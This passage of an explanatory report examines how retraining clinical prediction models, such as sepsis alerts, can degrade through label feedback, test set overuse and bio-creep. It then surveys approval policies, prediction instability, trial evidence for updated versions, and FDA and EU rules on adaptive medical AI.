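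The model now influences clinicians' suspicions, which already affected the labels before there was a model. In the formula for recorded labels, s and c therefore now depend on whether the patient had an alert. Extra tests can also make labels more accurate by finding infections that doctors would have missed. But if only flagged patients get the tests, the next model will rank unflagged patients too low, as it would any group that doctors test less.

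The evidence for this in sepsis is thin and indirect. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports that a hospital recorded 59 cases in 2007, when staff screened patients manually, and 95 in 2010, when electronic screening began. Staff also measured lactate more often and took more blood cultures before giving antibiotics. The increase in cases could come from real infections that staff used to miss, mistaken diagnoses, or more patients. The count had also risen from 34 to 59 between 2006 and 2007, before the electronic system existed.

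The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that alerts were associated with closer adherence to recommended tests and treatments. This supports the first step, from alert to changed care, but doesn't show that false diagnoses followed. The results on lactate testing also showed signs of publication bias, so studies with less striking results may be missing.

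In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, 80.3% of 659 children with an alert at admission had a blood culture, but staff managed only 8.2% as having sepsis. Many of the children might have had the culture without the alert. If few alerts lead to treatment for sepsis, few false alarms probably lead to a sepsis label, at least at that hospital.

### How false alarms improve the score

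The hypothetical hospital's model sends 1,700 alerts a year, 800 for patients with sepsis and 900 for patients without it. Suppose half of the 900 false alarms lead to a sepsis code, and all the other labels are correct.

| | Measured against true sepsis | Measured against recorded sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Correct alerts | 800 | 1,250 |
| False alarms | 900 | 450 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 200 |
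| Precision | 47% | 74% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |

All three measures have improved, although the model and the patients are the same. The model still misses 200 people with sepsis and raises 900 false alarms. 450 people have been wrongly diagnosed with sepsis, and some of them probably took antibiotics they didn't need.

The records now contain 1,450 cases, but the model predicted about 1,000, so the team concludes that the model underestimates risk and refits it. The flagged group's average predicted risk rises from 47% to 74%. Patients just below the threshold get higher scores too, because they resemble the newly labelled cases, and some of them start to trigger alerts.

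The team could try to prevent this by choosing a new threshold after every refit, so that the false positive rate stays at 10%. But it can only measure that rate against the recorded labels. Let r be the rate it aims for, f the current true false positive rate, and p the share of false alarms that become recorded cases. Among patients without sepsis, a share pf now count as cases, and the other 1 − pf still count as non-cases. The team lowers the threshold until it flags a share r of the recorded non-cases. The relabelled patients stay above the threshold, so the next true rate is

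f′ = pf + r(1 − pf) = r + p(1 − r)f

In the long run, f settles at r / (1 − p(1 − r)). With r = 10%, the true false positive rate develops like this:

| Share of false alarms that become recorded cases | After one update | After five updates | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 12.3% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| 75% | 16.8% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| 100% | 19.0% | 46.9% | 100% |

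Each version has a measured rate of exactly 10% when the team approves it. The example assumes that the team uses only the latest year's records and that the model ranks patients in the same order throughout. AUROC against true sepsis therefore never changes, even in the last row, where the hospital flags every patient.

### Simulated feedback on intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with real patient data. They took 31,269 samples from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. Each had 47 features, and about 10% of the patients died. The simulation went as follows:

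1. Train a model to predict death and choose a threshold that gives a set false positive rate, usually 20%.
2. Apply the model to a batch of new patients.
3. If it predicts death for a patient who survived, change the label to death with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model. Leave all other labels alone.
4. Update the model on the altered batch, then choose a new threshold that gives the same false positive rate on the original and altered data together.
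5. Test the model on patients whose labels the simulation never alters, and repeat.

Only false positives change labels in this simulation. Adam and colleagues had in mind a patient who could survive but dies after doctors switch to palliative care because the model predicted death. If the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the label stays correct.

In one experiment, researchers shuffled the records so that real changes over time could not affect the results, then updated a logistic regression about 50 times. AUROC stayed stable while the false positive rate kept climbing. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, and some threshold would still have restored the original rate, but using the altered labels to choose the threshold gave the wrong one. The false positive rate rose even more when the researchers kept the first threshold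 throughout.

AUROC sometimes fell under feedback. With the records in date order, a random forest updated under feedback did worse than one trained on 1996–97 data and never updated. Without feedback, the updated model did much better than the static one. A hospital that sees its static model decline therefore can't assume that updating it will help.

They also compared several ways to update a logistic regression. Fitting the model usually takes many small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. A full refit continues until the weights barely change, while an online update may take just one step for each new batch of data.

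| Update | Data used | Rise in the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Latest batch only | Largest |
| Single step | Everything since release | Sharp at first, later close to a full refit on all data |
| Single step | Original training data and everything since | Among the smallest |
| Full refit | Original training data and everything since | Among the smallest |
| Full refit | Past year only | Among the largest |

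The choice of data seems to matter more than the number of steps. The original labels date from before the model's release, so keeping them dilutes the false ones. Keeping old data conflicts with the advice for other kinds of change. Nestor and colleagues found that models refitted only on the past year adapted fastest after the same hospital replaced its record system in 2008, but that schedule was one of the worst under feedback.

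One possible warning sign is a sudden rise in sensitivity against the recorded labels after release, like the rise from 80% to 86% at the hypothetical hospital. Adam and colleagues tested this sign with a model that had an initial false positive rate of 5%. When they had trained the model on 1,000 patients, detection took 440 new patients, and the false positive rate had barely changed by then. When they had trained it on 100, detection took only 40 new patients, but the false positive rate had already reached 25%. In a real hospital, better diagnosis of flagged patients could also raise measured sensitivity, so someone would still have to review charts to find the cause.

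### Error amplification

The same team studied this loop in a second simulation, reported in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). They define error amplification as a model getting worse because it is updated on data that its own predictions have corrupted. A true label of 1 stays 1. If the true label is 0 but the model predicts 1, the new label becomes 1 with probability p; otherwise it stays 0. The definition excludes correct warnings that prevent an outcome, because those need different remedies.

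In all but one experiment, p is 1, so every false positive becomes a label, as it would in a fully autonomous system with no clinician to question it. The results therefore describe a worst case. Like the 2020 results, they come from a simulation rather than from a hospital that had this problem.

The choice of threshold had a large effect. Many developers choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. On the intensive-care data, that threshold gave an initial false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 9%, had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but the models that used it had a higher average AUROC after 2002. Adam and colleagues suggest simulating several updates on held-out data before release and choosing the threshold that performs best on average across them.

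The same false positive rate does more damage when the disease is rare. With a false positive rate of 10%, a model produces 900 false alarms for every 1,000 true cases if the condition affects 10% of patients, and 9,900 if it affects 1%. If all 9,900 became positive labels, fewer than one recorded case in ten would be real.

More flexible models were also more vulnerable. Without feedback, a neural network with four hidden layers eventually outperformed logistic regression. With feedback and an initial false positive rate of 20%, the network deteriorated much faster because it could fit the false labels more closely. At an initial rate of 10%, there was no clear difference between the two. Standard methods for stopping a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as randomly switching off some of its units during training, slowed the decline substantially. Comparing models on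 validation data before release wouldn't measure any of these effects, and could favour the model that will deteriorate fastest.

Many small updates led to a clearly worse AUROC than a few large ones when the researchers used a sliding window that discarded older records, but were no worse when they kept all the old data. At the invented hospital, 450 false labels make up 4.5% of a year's records, but only 0.75% if the team trains on that year together with five earlier, unaffected years. A window that contains only records from after the release has no unaffected years to dilute the false labels.

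### Removing suspect labels

Simple remedies worked surprisingly well in both studies. On the intensive-care data, discarding every new patient the model had flagged, whatever the outcome, worked best. In the 2020 simulation, this came close to the best possible result, which the researchers obtained by removing exactly the false labels. Randomly dropping enough positive cases to restore their original share worked nearly as well.

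These results may not carry over to other data. Dropping flagged patients improved AUROC even when there was no feedback, which suggests that something about this dataset suited the method. Dropping them also leaves the model with no new records of patients above its threshold, as with self-negating predictions.

More sophisticated methods look for individual false labels. One retrains the model without each record in turn and checks whether performance improves. On a credit-risk dataset, none of these methods found the false labels more reliably than chance. This is probably because the false labels match what the model already predicts, so they don't stand out among similar records as random mistakes often do.

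*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a milder approach, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction may have influenced. In the ECMO example, this would slow the fall from 9% towards 0%, but it couldn't show how many patients ECMO would save unless some of them received it.

A silent trial, such as the University of Michigan's year-long test of its *C. difficile* model, can't reveal error amplification before release because clinicians don't see the output. They can't act on false alarms, so p is zero. Such a trial can show that the false positive rate is 10% on the day of release, but not what will happen once staff start to respond.

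### Harm with a better AUROC

A self-fulfilling prediction can do harm without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with better predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

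Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Survive six months, everyone treated | Survive six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Using the model leads to 20 more deaths, and its AUROC rises because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. The model was accurate from the start, since patients with fast-growing tumours did have worse survival, but the hospital wrongly assumed that a poor outlook meant treatment wouldn't help.

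Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Whether this does harm depends on how much those patients would have gained from treatment, which AUROC doesn't measure.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when harm and a good AUROC can coexist. In their setup, a single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the model leads it to treat only one group. Only one group's care changes, so the direction of the change in AUROC depends on whether that group's outcomes move towards or away from the other's. If treatment helps both groups, there are four possibilities:

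| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | AUROC | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only those with a good outlook | Rises | Harmful |
| No one | Only those with a good outlook | Rises | Beneficial |
| Everyone | Only those at high risk | Falls | Harmful |
| No one | Only those at high risk | Falls | Beneficial |

A team therefore can't tell from a change in AUROC whether patients benefited unless it also knows how patients were treated before. In numerical experiments, AUROC could rise by more than 0.1 under a harmful policy even when treatment effects weren't extreme. The proof doesn't cover models with many features, or hospitals that already varied their treatment, so teams can't apply the table directly to most real models.

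The harm does affect calibration. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. The paper proves that a model can stay calibrated both before and after release only if its use changes nobody's outcome. If the same predictions match the outcomes in both periods, the outcomes must be the same in both. But a beneficial change breaks calibration too, so poor calibration shows only that something has changed.

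Retraining would remove even this signal. The refitted model predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and 20% of these patients survive. The new version is calibrated before and after its release because the update doesn't change how patients are treated, and the 20 additional deaths now look like an expected result of the disease.

### Pilots that mislead

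Many hospitals try a model on a few wards before using it everywhere. Staff on those wards may respond to it differently from staff elsewhere, so the pilot's records may be a poor guide to what will happen in the rest of the hospital. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies the general problem of learning from a sample when predictions change the sample, the wider population or both.

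The paper proves upper limits on the resulting error. In the worst case, predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the population. For example, false alarms on the pilot wards might be recorded as cases, making the model seem excellent, while staff in the rest of the hospital might respond to alerts by preventing the events. Each refit on the pilot's records would then move the model further from what the other wards need. This scenario illustrates a mathematical bound, and the paper doesn't report observing it in any hospital.

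The limit grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. It can also grow with each retraining, exponentially if the model and the data react strongly enough to each other. The researchers illustrated it with records of 60,147 German job seekers, 1,816 of whom (3%) had at least one feature change within 14 days. The error on the whole population could exceed the error on the sample by up to 0.3 units of log loss, and the reactions accounted for 0.29 of that. For comparison, predicting a 10% risk for everyone at the invented hospital gives a total log loss of 0.325. A guarantee this loose is of little practical use, although the real error could be much smaller.

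The paper's advice on retraining is more useful. The first model, fitted before anyone had reacted to its predictions, has the tightest guarantee of any version. Later records are still valuable for estimating how many people respond to predictions. A hospital following this advice would keep the original model and use the new data to measure that model's influence. But the theory doesn't separately account for new treatments or a new record system, which are usually why a hospital wants to retrain.

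### Clinicians' scepticism

Clinicians can weaken the loop by questioning the model's alarms. If the share of false alarms that become labels falls from 100% to 50%, the formula for the false positive rate gives a long-run rate of 18% instead of 100%. In their 2020 simulation, Adam and colleagues varied clinicians' trust in the model from 50% to 100% and found that lower trust considerably slowed the rise in the false positive rate. The clinicians' own false positive rate, varied from 1% to 20%, mattered much less than the model's.

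Having clinicians question alerts can work better than sending fewer alerts. In the 2022 study, a model with a 20% false positive rate whose errors became labels half the time deteriorated less than one with a 10% rate whose errors always became labels, although both started with about the same number of false labels. A stricter threshold removes only the errors closest to it, whereas the simulated clinicians corrected errors at random, including some with high scores. Real clinicians probably find high-scoring errors harder to reject, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

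The hospital data suggest that staff are far from following every alert. In electronic sepsis screening, there was one medical evaluation for every five alerts and about one diagnosis for every 20. In Qatar, staff managed roughly 8% of flagged children as having sepsis. If the same share of false alarms were labeled as sepsis, the formula would raise a 10% false positive rate to only 10.8%. This comparison is rough because being treated for sepsis isn't the same as being labeled with it in a training set. Still, the simulations that assume complete trust probably overstate the danger for sepsis alerts. They may be closer to reality for forecasts of death, because withdrawing treatment can make almost any prediction of death come true.

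Clinicians who doubt the model will sometimes dismiss a correct alert. Their scepticism may also fade. Adam and colleagues simulated clinicians who trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the decline of one type of model but not of a random forest. The random forest's false positive rate on the original training data fell as its threshold rose, so trust increased. The simulation calculated trust from unaltered labels, which staff on a ward don't have. Staff at the invented hospital would see a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, and a precision of 74% instead of 47%, and would have good reason to trust the model more.

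Asking clinicians afterwards whether an alert was right may not help, because the alert may have influenced their opinion. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's judgement just before and just after they see the prediction, but only for a small random sample of patients, to limit the extra work. If clinicians often change their minds to agree with the model, the team has reason to distrust the labels that follow.

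## Testing and approving each new version

A hospital can test every new version before clinicians see its output and keep the old one if the new one fails. This helps only if the test is still good. A test can lose its value through repeated use, even when every label is correct and neither the patients nor their treatment has changed.

### How a test set wears out

Suppose a team trains 100 candidate versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them on the same 1,000 patients. If the candidates make their errors independently, their measured accuracies will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 83%, but the version that earned it will still be right 80% of the time on new patients.

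The effect is larger for sensitivity because it is measured only on patients who have the condition. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis and every candidate truly detects 80% of cases, the highest-scoring candidate will appear to detect nearly 90%.

In practice, candidate models learn from mostly the same records and tend to make the same mistakes, so luck inflates the winner's measured accuracy less than it would if their scores were independent. If the correlation between their scores is 0.9, the inflation falls from about 3 percentage points to 1.

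A lucky test result can hurt patients if it lets a worse version pass, but not if it only decides between equally good candidates. Suppose the hospital requires a measured accuracy of 80%. A version with a true accuracy of 78% has a 6% or 7% chance of reaching that in a test on 1,000 patients. If the team tries 20 such versions with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 75%.

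A team can do this without meaning to. A developer sees that the latest change lowered the test score, undoes the change and tries another. After enough rounds, the test patients' data has influenced the model's design, even though nobody trained the model on it.

The simplest remedy is to test each version on new patients, but labelling their data carefully is expensive. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use the same test data many times. The team never sees the test data. It submits each version to a program that compares the version's scores on the training and test data. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the team learns almost nothing new about the test patients. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the test score with a little random noise added, which makes it hard to exploit small,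 accidental gains. The program limits how many of these noisy test scores it returns, and once the team reaches the limit, it needs new test data.

Gossmann, Pezeshk and Sahiner (2018) applied the reusable holdout to updated medical algorithms in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*. In their simulations, ordinary reuse of test data led to overfitting even when developers received only one overall score per test. The reusable holdout greatly reduced this overfitting but made the scores slightly less certain. They also extended part of the theory to AUROC.

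Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that approaches like the reusable holdout can't evaluate a version that needs a measurement nobody took before. If the new version uses a blood marker that the hospital introduced last year, the old test patients have no value for it. And if the test labels are wrong, the reusable holdout gives a reliable estimate only of how well the model agrees with those labels.

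### Fixed and rolling test sets

A team can keep one fixed set of test patients or replace the set regularly with recent ones. If it changes the model and the test patients at the same time, it can't tell which of them moved the score. The solution is to run both versions on both sets. The sensitivities might look like this:

| | Patients from 2020 | Patients from this year |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 74% |
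| New version | 79% | 78% |

On current patients, the new version catches four more of every hundred cases than the old one. If the team compared only the score each version got at its own release, it would see a fall from 80% to 78% and might reject the update.

That conclusion depends on this year's labels being right. A rolling set comes from the period when clinicians were using the old version, so some of its diagnoses may have begun as false alarms, and some of its patients may have stayed well because of an alert. The new version learned from records altered in the same ways, so it will tend to look better on the rolling set and worse on the fixed one. The table shows this pattern, so its four numbers could come from either real progress or altered labels.

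A fixed test set of records from before the first release avoids this problem. In the example with alternating scores, the second model looks perfectly calibrated on records from the period of use, but on records from before the first release it predicts 100 events among the 1,000 high-risk patients, when 400 occurred.

But a fixed test set becomes outdated as record systems and treatments change. When the hospital behind the MIMIC-III database replaced its record system in 2008, every measurement got a new identifier. A test set from 2007 would contain only the old identifiers, so a model refitted for the new system would look useless on it unless someone translated them. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts today's lower death rate after heart surgery would score worse on a test set from 2010. Each use of a fixed test set also makes it slightly less reliable for judging later versions.

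Hospitals can reduce the trade-off by keeping both sets and having doctors review charts from the rolling set whenever the two give different results. The reviewers can remove a mistaken sepsis diagnosis, but they can't restore an event that treatment prevented. To account for those events, the hospital needs data from recent patients whose care the model didn't affect.

### Decline through a series of approved updates

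Most approval rules allow a new version to be slightly worse than the current one, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 septic patients a year accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points below its predecessor's. Ten updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 75%, and the model would catch 750 septic patients a year instead of 900. Researchers call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, which may have to show only that each new drug is not much worse than the last one.

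Feng and colleagues studied how an automatic approval rule could prevent it. In their setup, a candidate is acceptable if it is no more than a set margin worse than the reference version on every measure and better on at least one. They used sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 points. They then compared six policies:

- **Fixed:** keep the original version forever.
- **Blind:** accept every update.
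- **Baseline:** accept a version that passes a statistical test against the original.
- **Reset:** accept a version that passes the same test against the version now in use.
- **BAC** (bad approval count): accept a version only if it passes against every version accepted so far, and limit the expected number of mistaken approvals.
- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios): do the same, but allow more approvals once a version has proved better than earlier ones.

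BAC works through the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each candidate's tests use up part of an error budget, and BAC restores that amount after a set number of periods (15 in the simulations). Otherwise, the budget would eventually run out and approvals would nearly stop. BABR also adds to the budget when an approved version proves superior to the previous benchmark.

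The researchers simulated several kinds of developer. One submitted versions that slowly got worse by losing 2.5 points on one measure and gaining 1.25 on the other, then doing the reverse. Another submitted versions that improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. A third refitted the same logistic regression on a growing dataset. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version.

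| Policy | Slow decline | Alternating | Refits on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Under Reset, the slowly declining developer got about nine updates approved, and its model lost more than 7 points of sensitivity and almost as much specificity. Baseline prevented this because every version had to pass a comparison with the original. But Baseline did badly with the alternating developer. Once the version in use was much better than the original, almost any update could beat the original, including ones that undid earlier progress. BAC and BABR handled both developers well.

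Policies such as BAC do delay good updates. When the developer refitted the model on more data, average specificity over the whole simulation was 85.8% under BAC and 92.8% under Blind, although the final versions were almost equally good. Keeping the original model was by far the worst choice for that developer, which is a fair argument against locking models forever.

These policies depend on having enough cases. Suppose two versions are equally sensitive but disagree about 10% of septic patients. For an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% error level, that the new version is no more than 2 points less sensitive, a team needs about

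(1.64 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

septic patients. The invented hospital would have to wait about 18 months for them. If it retrains every quarter, it must accept a wider margin, reuse old test patients or approve versions on weak evidence. The supply of well-labelled cases probably limits safe retraining more than computing power does.

### Approving updates while patients change

The error guarantees of BAC and BABR assume a constant population. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails by simulating a developer whose new versions were worse on average than the current one. If performance rose and fell over time but the candidate was always worse, the policy still worked. If the candidate was sometimes temporarily better, BAC approved versions at the wrong moments. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a hospital that never updated. The researchers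 recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy.

That condition fits retraining poorly, since hospitals mostly retrain because something has changed. Feng and colleagues also admit that neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

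*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) handles changing populations by trying many approval rules at once, rather than fixing one in advance. Some rules accept updates quickly, and others are more cautious. After each period, the method gives more weight to the rules that would have led to smaller losses on the latest patients. Each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−η × total loss), where η sets how quickly the weights respond to losses. With η = 1, a rule with a total loss of 10 gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a rule with a total loss of 12.

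The method can also decline to make a prediction. In that case clinicians get no score, and the method counts a fixed loss, δ. A version is eligible only if a cautious estimate of its loss is below roughly δ. This guarantees that the average loss stays at or below δ + ε, where ε is a small margin chosen in advance. If δ is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the average loss is at most 0.12, however bad the developer's updates are. In simulations and on real data, the method declined more often when performance dropped frequently, and approved updates quickly when conditions were stable.

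The guarantee requires that conditions change by only a limited amount from one period to the next. The 2008 change of record system would probably violate that requirement, because it disrupted almost every input overnight. The method also needs a correct label for a representative sample of patients in every period. Feng deliberately allows the model to influence later patients, so feedback doesn't invalidate the guarantee. But the loss is still calculated from recorded outcomes. If successful alerts make high-risk patients look safe, a version that predicts low risk for them will have a low loss and can be approved without violating the guarantee.

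### Patients whose predictions change

An update can change which patients get alerts without changing the model's average score. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 800 of 1,000 septic patients, but only 720 patients are in both groups. Sensitivity is 80% for both versions, but the new one misses 80 patients the old one caught and catches 80 others.

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in models that predict whether a young person with type 1 diabetes will have a bad week, defined as more than three episodes of blood sugar above 250 mg/dL lasting at least three hours each. They used about 11,300 weekly observations of 496 participants under 20 from four public datasets. They divided each dataset into six batches by date and simulated repeatedly updating a logistic regression with each of four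 strategies. The ranges in the table cover separate analyses by sex, age, caregivers' education and household income.

| Training data for each update | AUROC | Difference in sensitivity between groups | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (never updated) | 0.59–0.62 | 16–25 points | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13–20 points | 0.11 |
| Random sample of all past data, as large as one batch | 0.64–0.65 | 13–17 points | 0.09–0.10 |
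| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 12–17 points | 0.07–0.08 |

Arbitrariness here reflects how often models refitted on resampled data disagree about the same case. The random sample is about the same size as the latest batch, so its better results come from its variety. Using all past data improved stability further but barely changed the AUROC, so a team that looked only at AUROC would have had no reason to prefer using all the data.

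Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Even models with nearly the best performance disagreed with each other on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions, so many participants' predictions depended on which model was chosen. Such flips matter less here than they would with a strong model, because an AUROC of 0.65 means that many predictions were already unreliable.

Bilionis and colleagues report that flips were more common among girls, older children and participants from households with lower income or less education. For example, predictions were unstable for 5.4% of participants in lower-income households and 3.6% in higher-income ones. The study had only 496 participants, so that difference is four or five people, which is weak evidence of a general pattern. They also write that training on only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their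 averages support this for age, education and income, but the gap in sensitivity between sexes was smaller with the latest batch (13 points) than with all past data (16 points).

Instability also tends to be concentrated among patients at intermediate risk. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) describes a simulation in which repeated training runs had almost identical overall performance, but individual predictions varied, mainly for these patients. They are often near an alert threshold, where a small change in the score determines whether anyone checks on them. Some of the variation came from random steps in model fitting. Fitting methods without such steps gave stable predictions, so a team can remove part of the instability without new data.

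### Updates that clinicians can't interpret

Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which updates caused sharp drops in the performance of people working with AI, followed by a gradual recovery as they adjusted. A validation score for the model alone doesn't reflect this drop. If a hospital retrains a model often enough, its staff may never finish adjusting.

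Hatherley coined the term "update opacity" for cases in which even experts can't say why a model's current version gives a different output from an earlier one for the same input. The problem also affects doctors who work at two hospitals. If each hospital retrains its copy of a model on its own patients, the two copies can give the same doctor different answers about identical patients.

The usual tools for explaining AI don't solve this, because they explain only the current version. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a scan that influenced the output, but doesn't show what has changed since last month. Hatherley considers explanations that compare versions, and "update cards" that list changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. Both could overload clinicians, and nobody could keep the cards current for a model that changes every other day. He acknowledges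 that doctors change their minds too, but notes that a colleague can ask them why.

A more practical option is to limit how much the model's outputs change between versions. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct outputs that the new version also gets right. In the sepsis example, the old version caught 800 cases and the new one still catches 720 of them, so compatibility among the cases is 90%. A hospital could require 98%, or give clinicians a list of the kinds of patients the new version no longer flags. But the score counts an output as correct if it matches the recorded label. If false alarms have been recorded as diagnoses, high compatibility means that the new version reliably repeats them.

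### Whether a trial of one version supports the next

Unlike a validation score, a randomised trial can show whether a model helps patients. But by the time the results appear, the hospital may have replaced the version that was tested. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025), presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, gives conditions under which data from an earlier trial are enough to estimate, or at least bound, the effect of a version that the trial didn't test.

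For example, in a hypothetical trial of 20,000 patients, half get care with the first version of a model, and 300 of them die. The other half get usual care, and 350 die. The team then develops a second version, which would make the same alert decision as the first for 9,500 of the 10,000 patients in the model group. Of those 9,500 patients, 220 die. If clinicians respond to the second version in the same way, the results for these 9,500 patients also apply to it.

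The two versions disagree on the other 500 patients. Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0 to 500 of them could die under the second version, so total deaths could be anywhere from 220 to 720. Disagreement on 5% of patients is therefore enough to make the trial almost useless as evidence for the update.

Some reasonable assumptions narrow the range a lot. Say that 250 of the 500 lose their alert and 250 gain one.

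| | Deaths in the trial | Assumption | Deaths with the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same alert decision | 220 | Clinicians respond as before | 220 |
| Lose their alert | 30 with the alert, 45 among similar patients in usual care | Having no alert is like having no model | 45 |
| Gain an alert | 50 without the alert | An alert does no harm | At most 50 |

The total is at most 315, so the second version would still be better than usual care, though perhaps worse than the first. (This ignores chance, which matters with so few deaths.)

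Each assumption could fail. Staff may be reassured when a model raises no alert, but they wouldn't get that reassurance if there were no model. Extra alerts can take nurses away from other patients. Chen and Oberst stress that the effect of a prediction depends on how much clinicians trust the model, so patients who get the same output from both versions can still fare differently if the new version is less accurate for other patients. They recommend designing trials with future versions in mind. For instance, a trial that included two versions with different alert rules would provide direct evidence about more kinds of patients.

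Retraining on outcomes that the alerts have altered is particularly bad, because the patients who lose their alerts are the ones the alerts protected best. Losing alerts for those 5% of patients removes the benefit found in the trial, so a developer could no longer cite the original trial as evidence for the new version.

### Change plans in the United States

The FDA began work on rules for evolving algorithms with a 2019 discussion paper. Its current guidance, from August 2025, covers predetermined change control plans, which let a maker release specified updates without a new application. According to Afdideh and colleagues, a plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their likely effects.

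Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024 had such a plan. Dabek and colleagues later found 43 devices with one among those authorised from 2023 to 2025. If the two counts are comparable, about two-thirds of those 43 plans date from 2025, so use is growing quickly from a very low level.

The guidance tells makers to define tests and limits but largely lets them choose which ones. Afdideh and colleagues say it does not specify the metrics that should trigger an update or a return to the old version, the thresholds for acceptable performance, a method for detecting drift or a format for the records. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the FDA's earlier documents.

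There is a case for this flexibility, since a limit that suits a sepsis alert would not suit a brain scan. But it means a hospital can't assume that an authorised plan prevents bio-creep. A plan that compares each version with its predecessor works like Reset. The plan for Fibresolve, the lung-disease system, required the new version to meet the endpoints set for the original. This prevents performance from falling below those endpoints, but gains made after the original version can still be lost.

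### Device law and the AI Act in Europe

*Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* argues that Europe's device rules were written on the assumption that a maker can establish safety at one moment and that performance will then remain stable. A maker that significantly changes its software needs a new conformity assessment, the European procedure for showing that a device meets the rules. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, notes that hospitals that develop machine learning devices for their own use must also decide whether a change is significant and, if so, repeat the assessment. This would include an EU hospital that refits its own sepsis model.

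Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act lets a system that keeps learning after release change without a new assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Afdideh and colleagues point out that it's still unclear what counts as a "substantial modification" for changes outside the plan, although EU bodies have started to issue guidance.

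Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against such feedback loops. This fits false alarms that become labels, but it fits less well when a correct warning prevents the event, because the output was not biased and the recorded outcome is accurate. It's also debatable whether a model that a team refits once a year "continues to learn" in the Act's sense, even though it goes through the same loop.

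These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, a group that included medical devices when the Act was passed.

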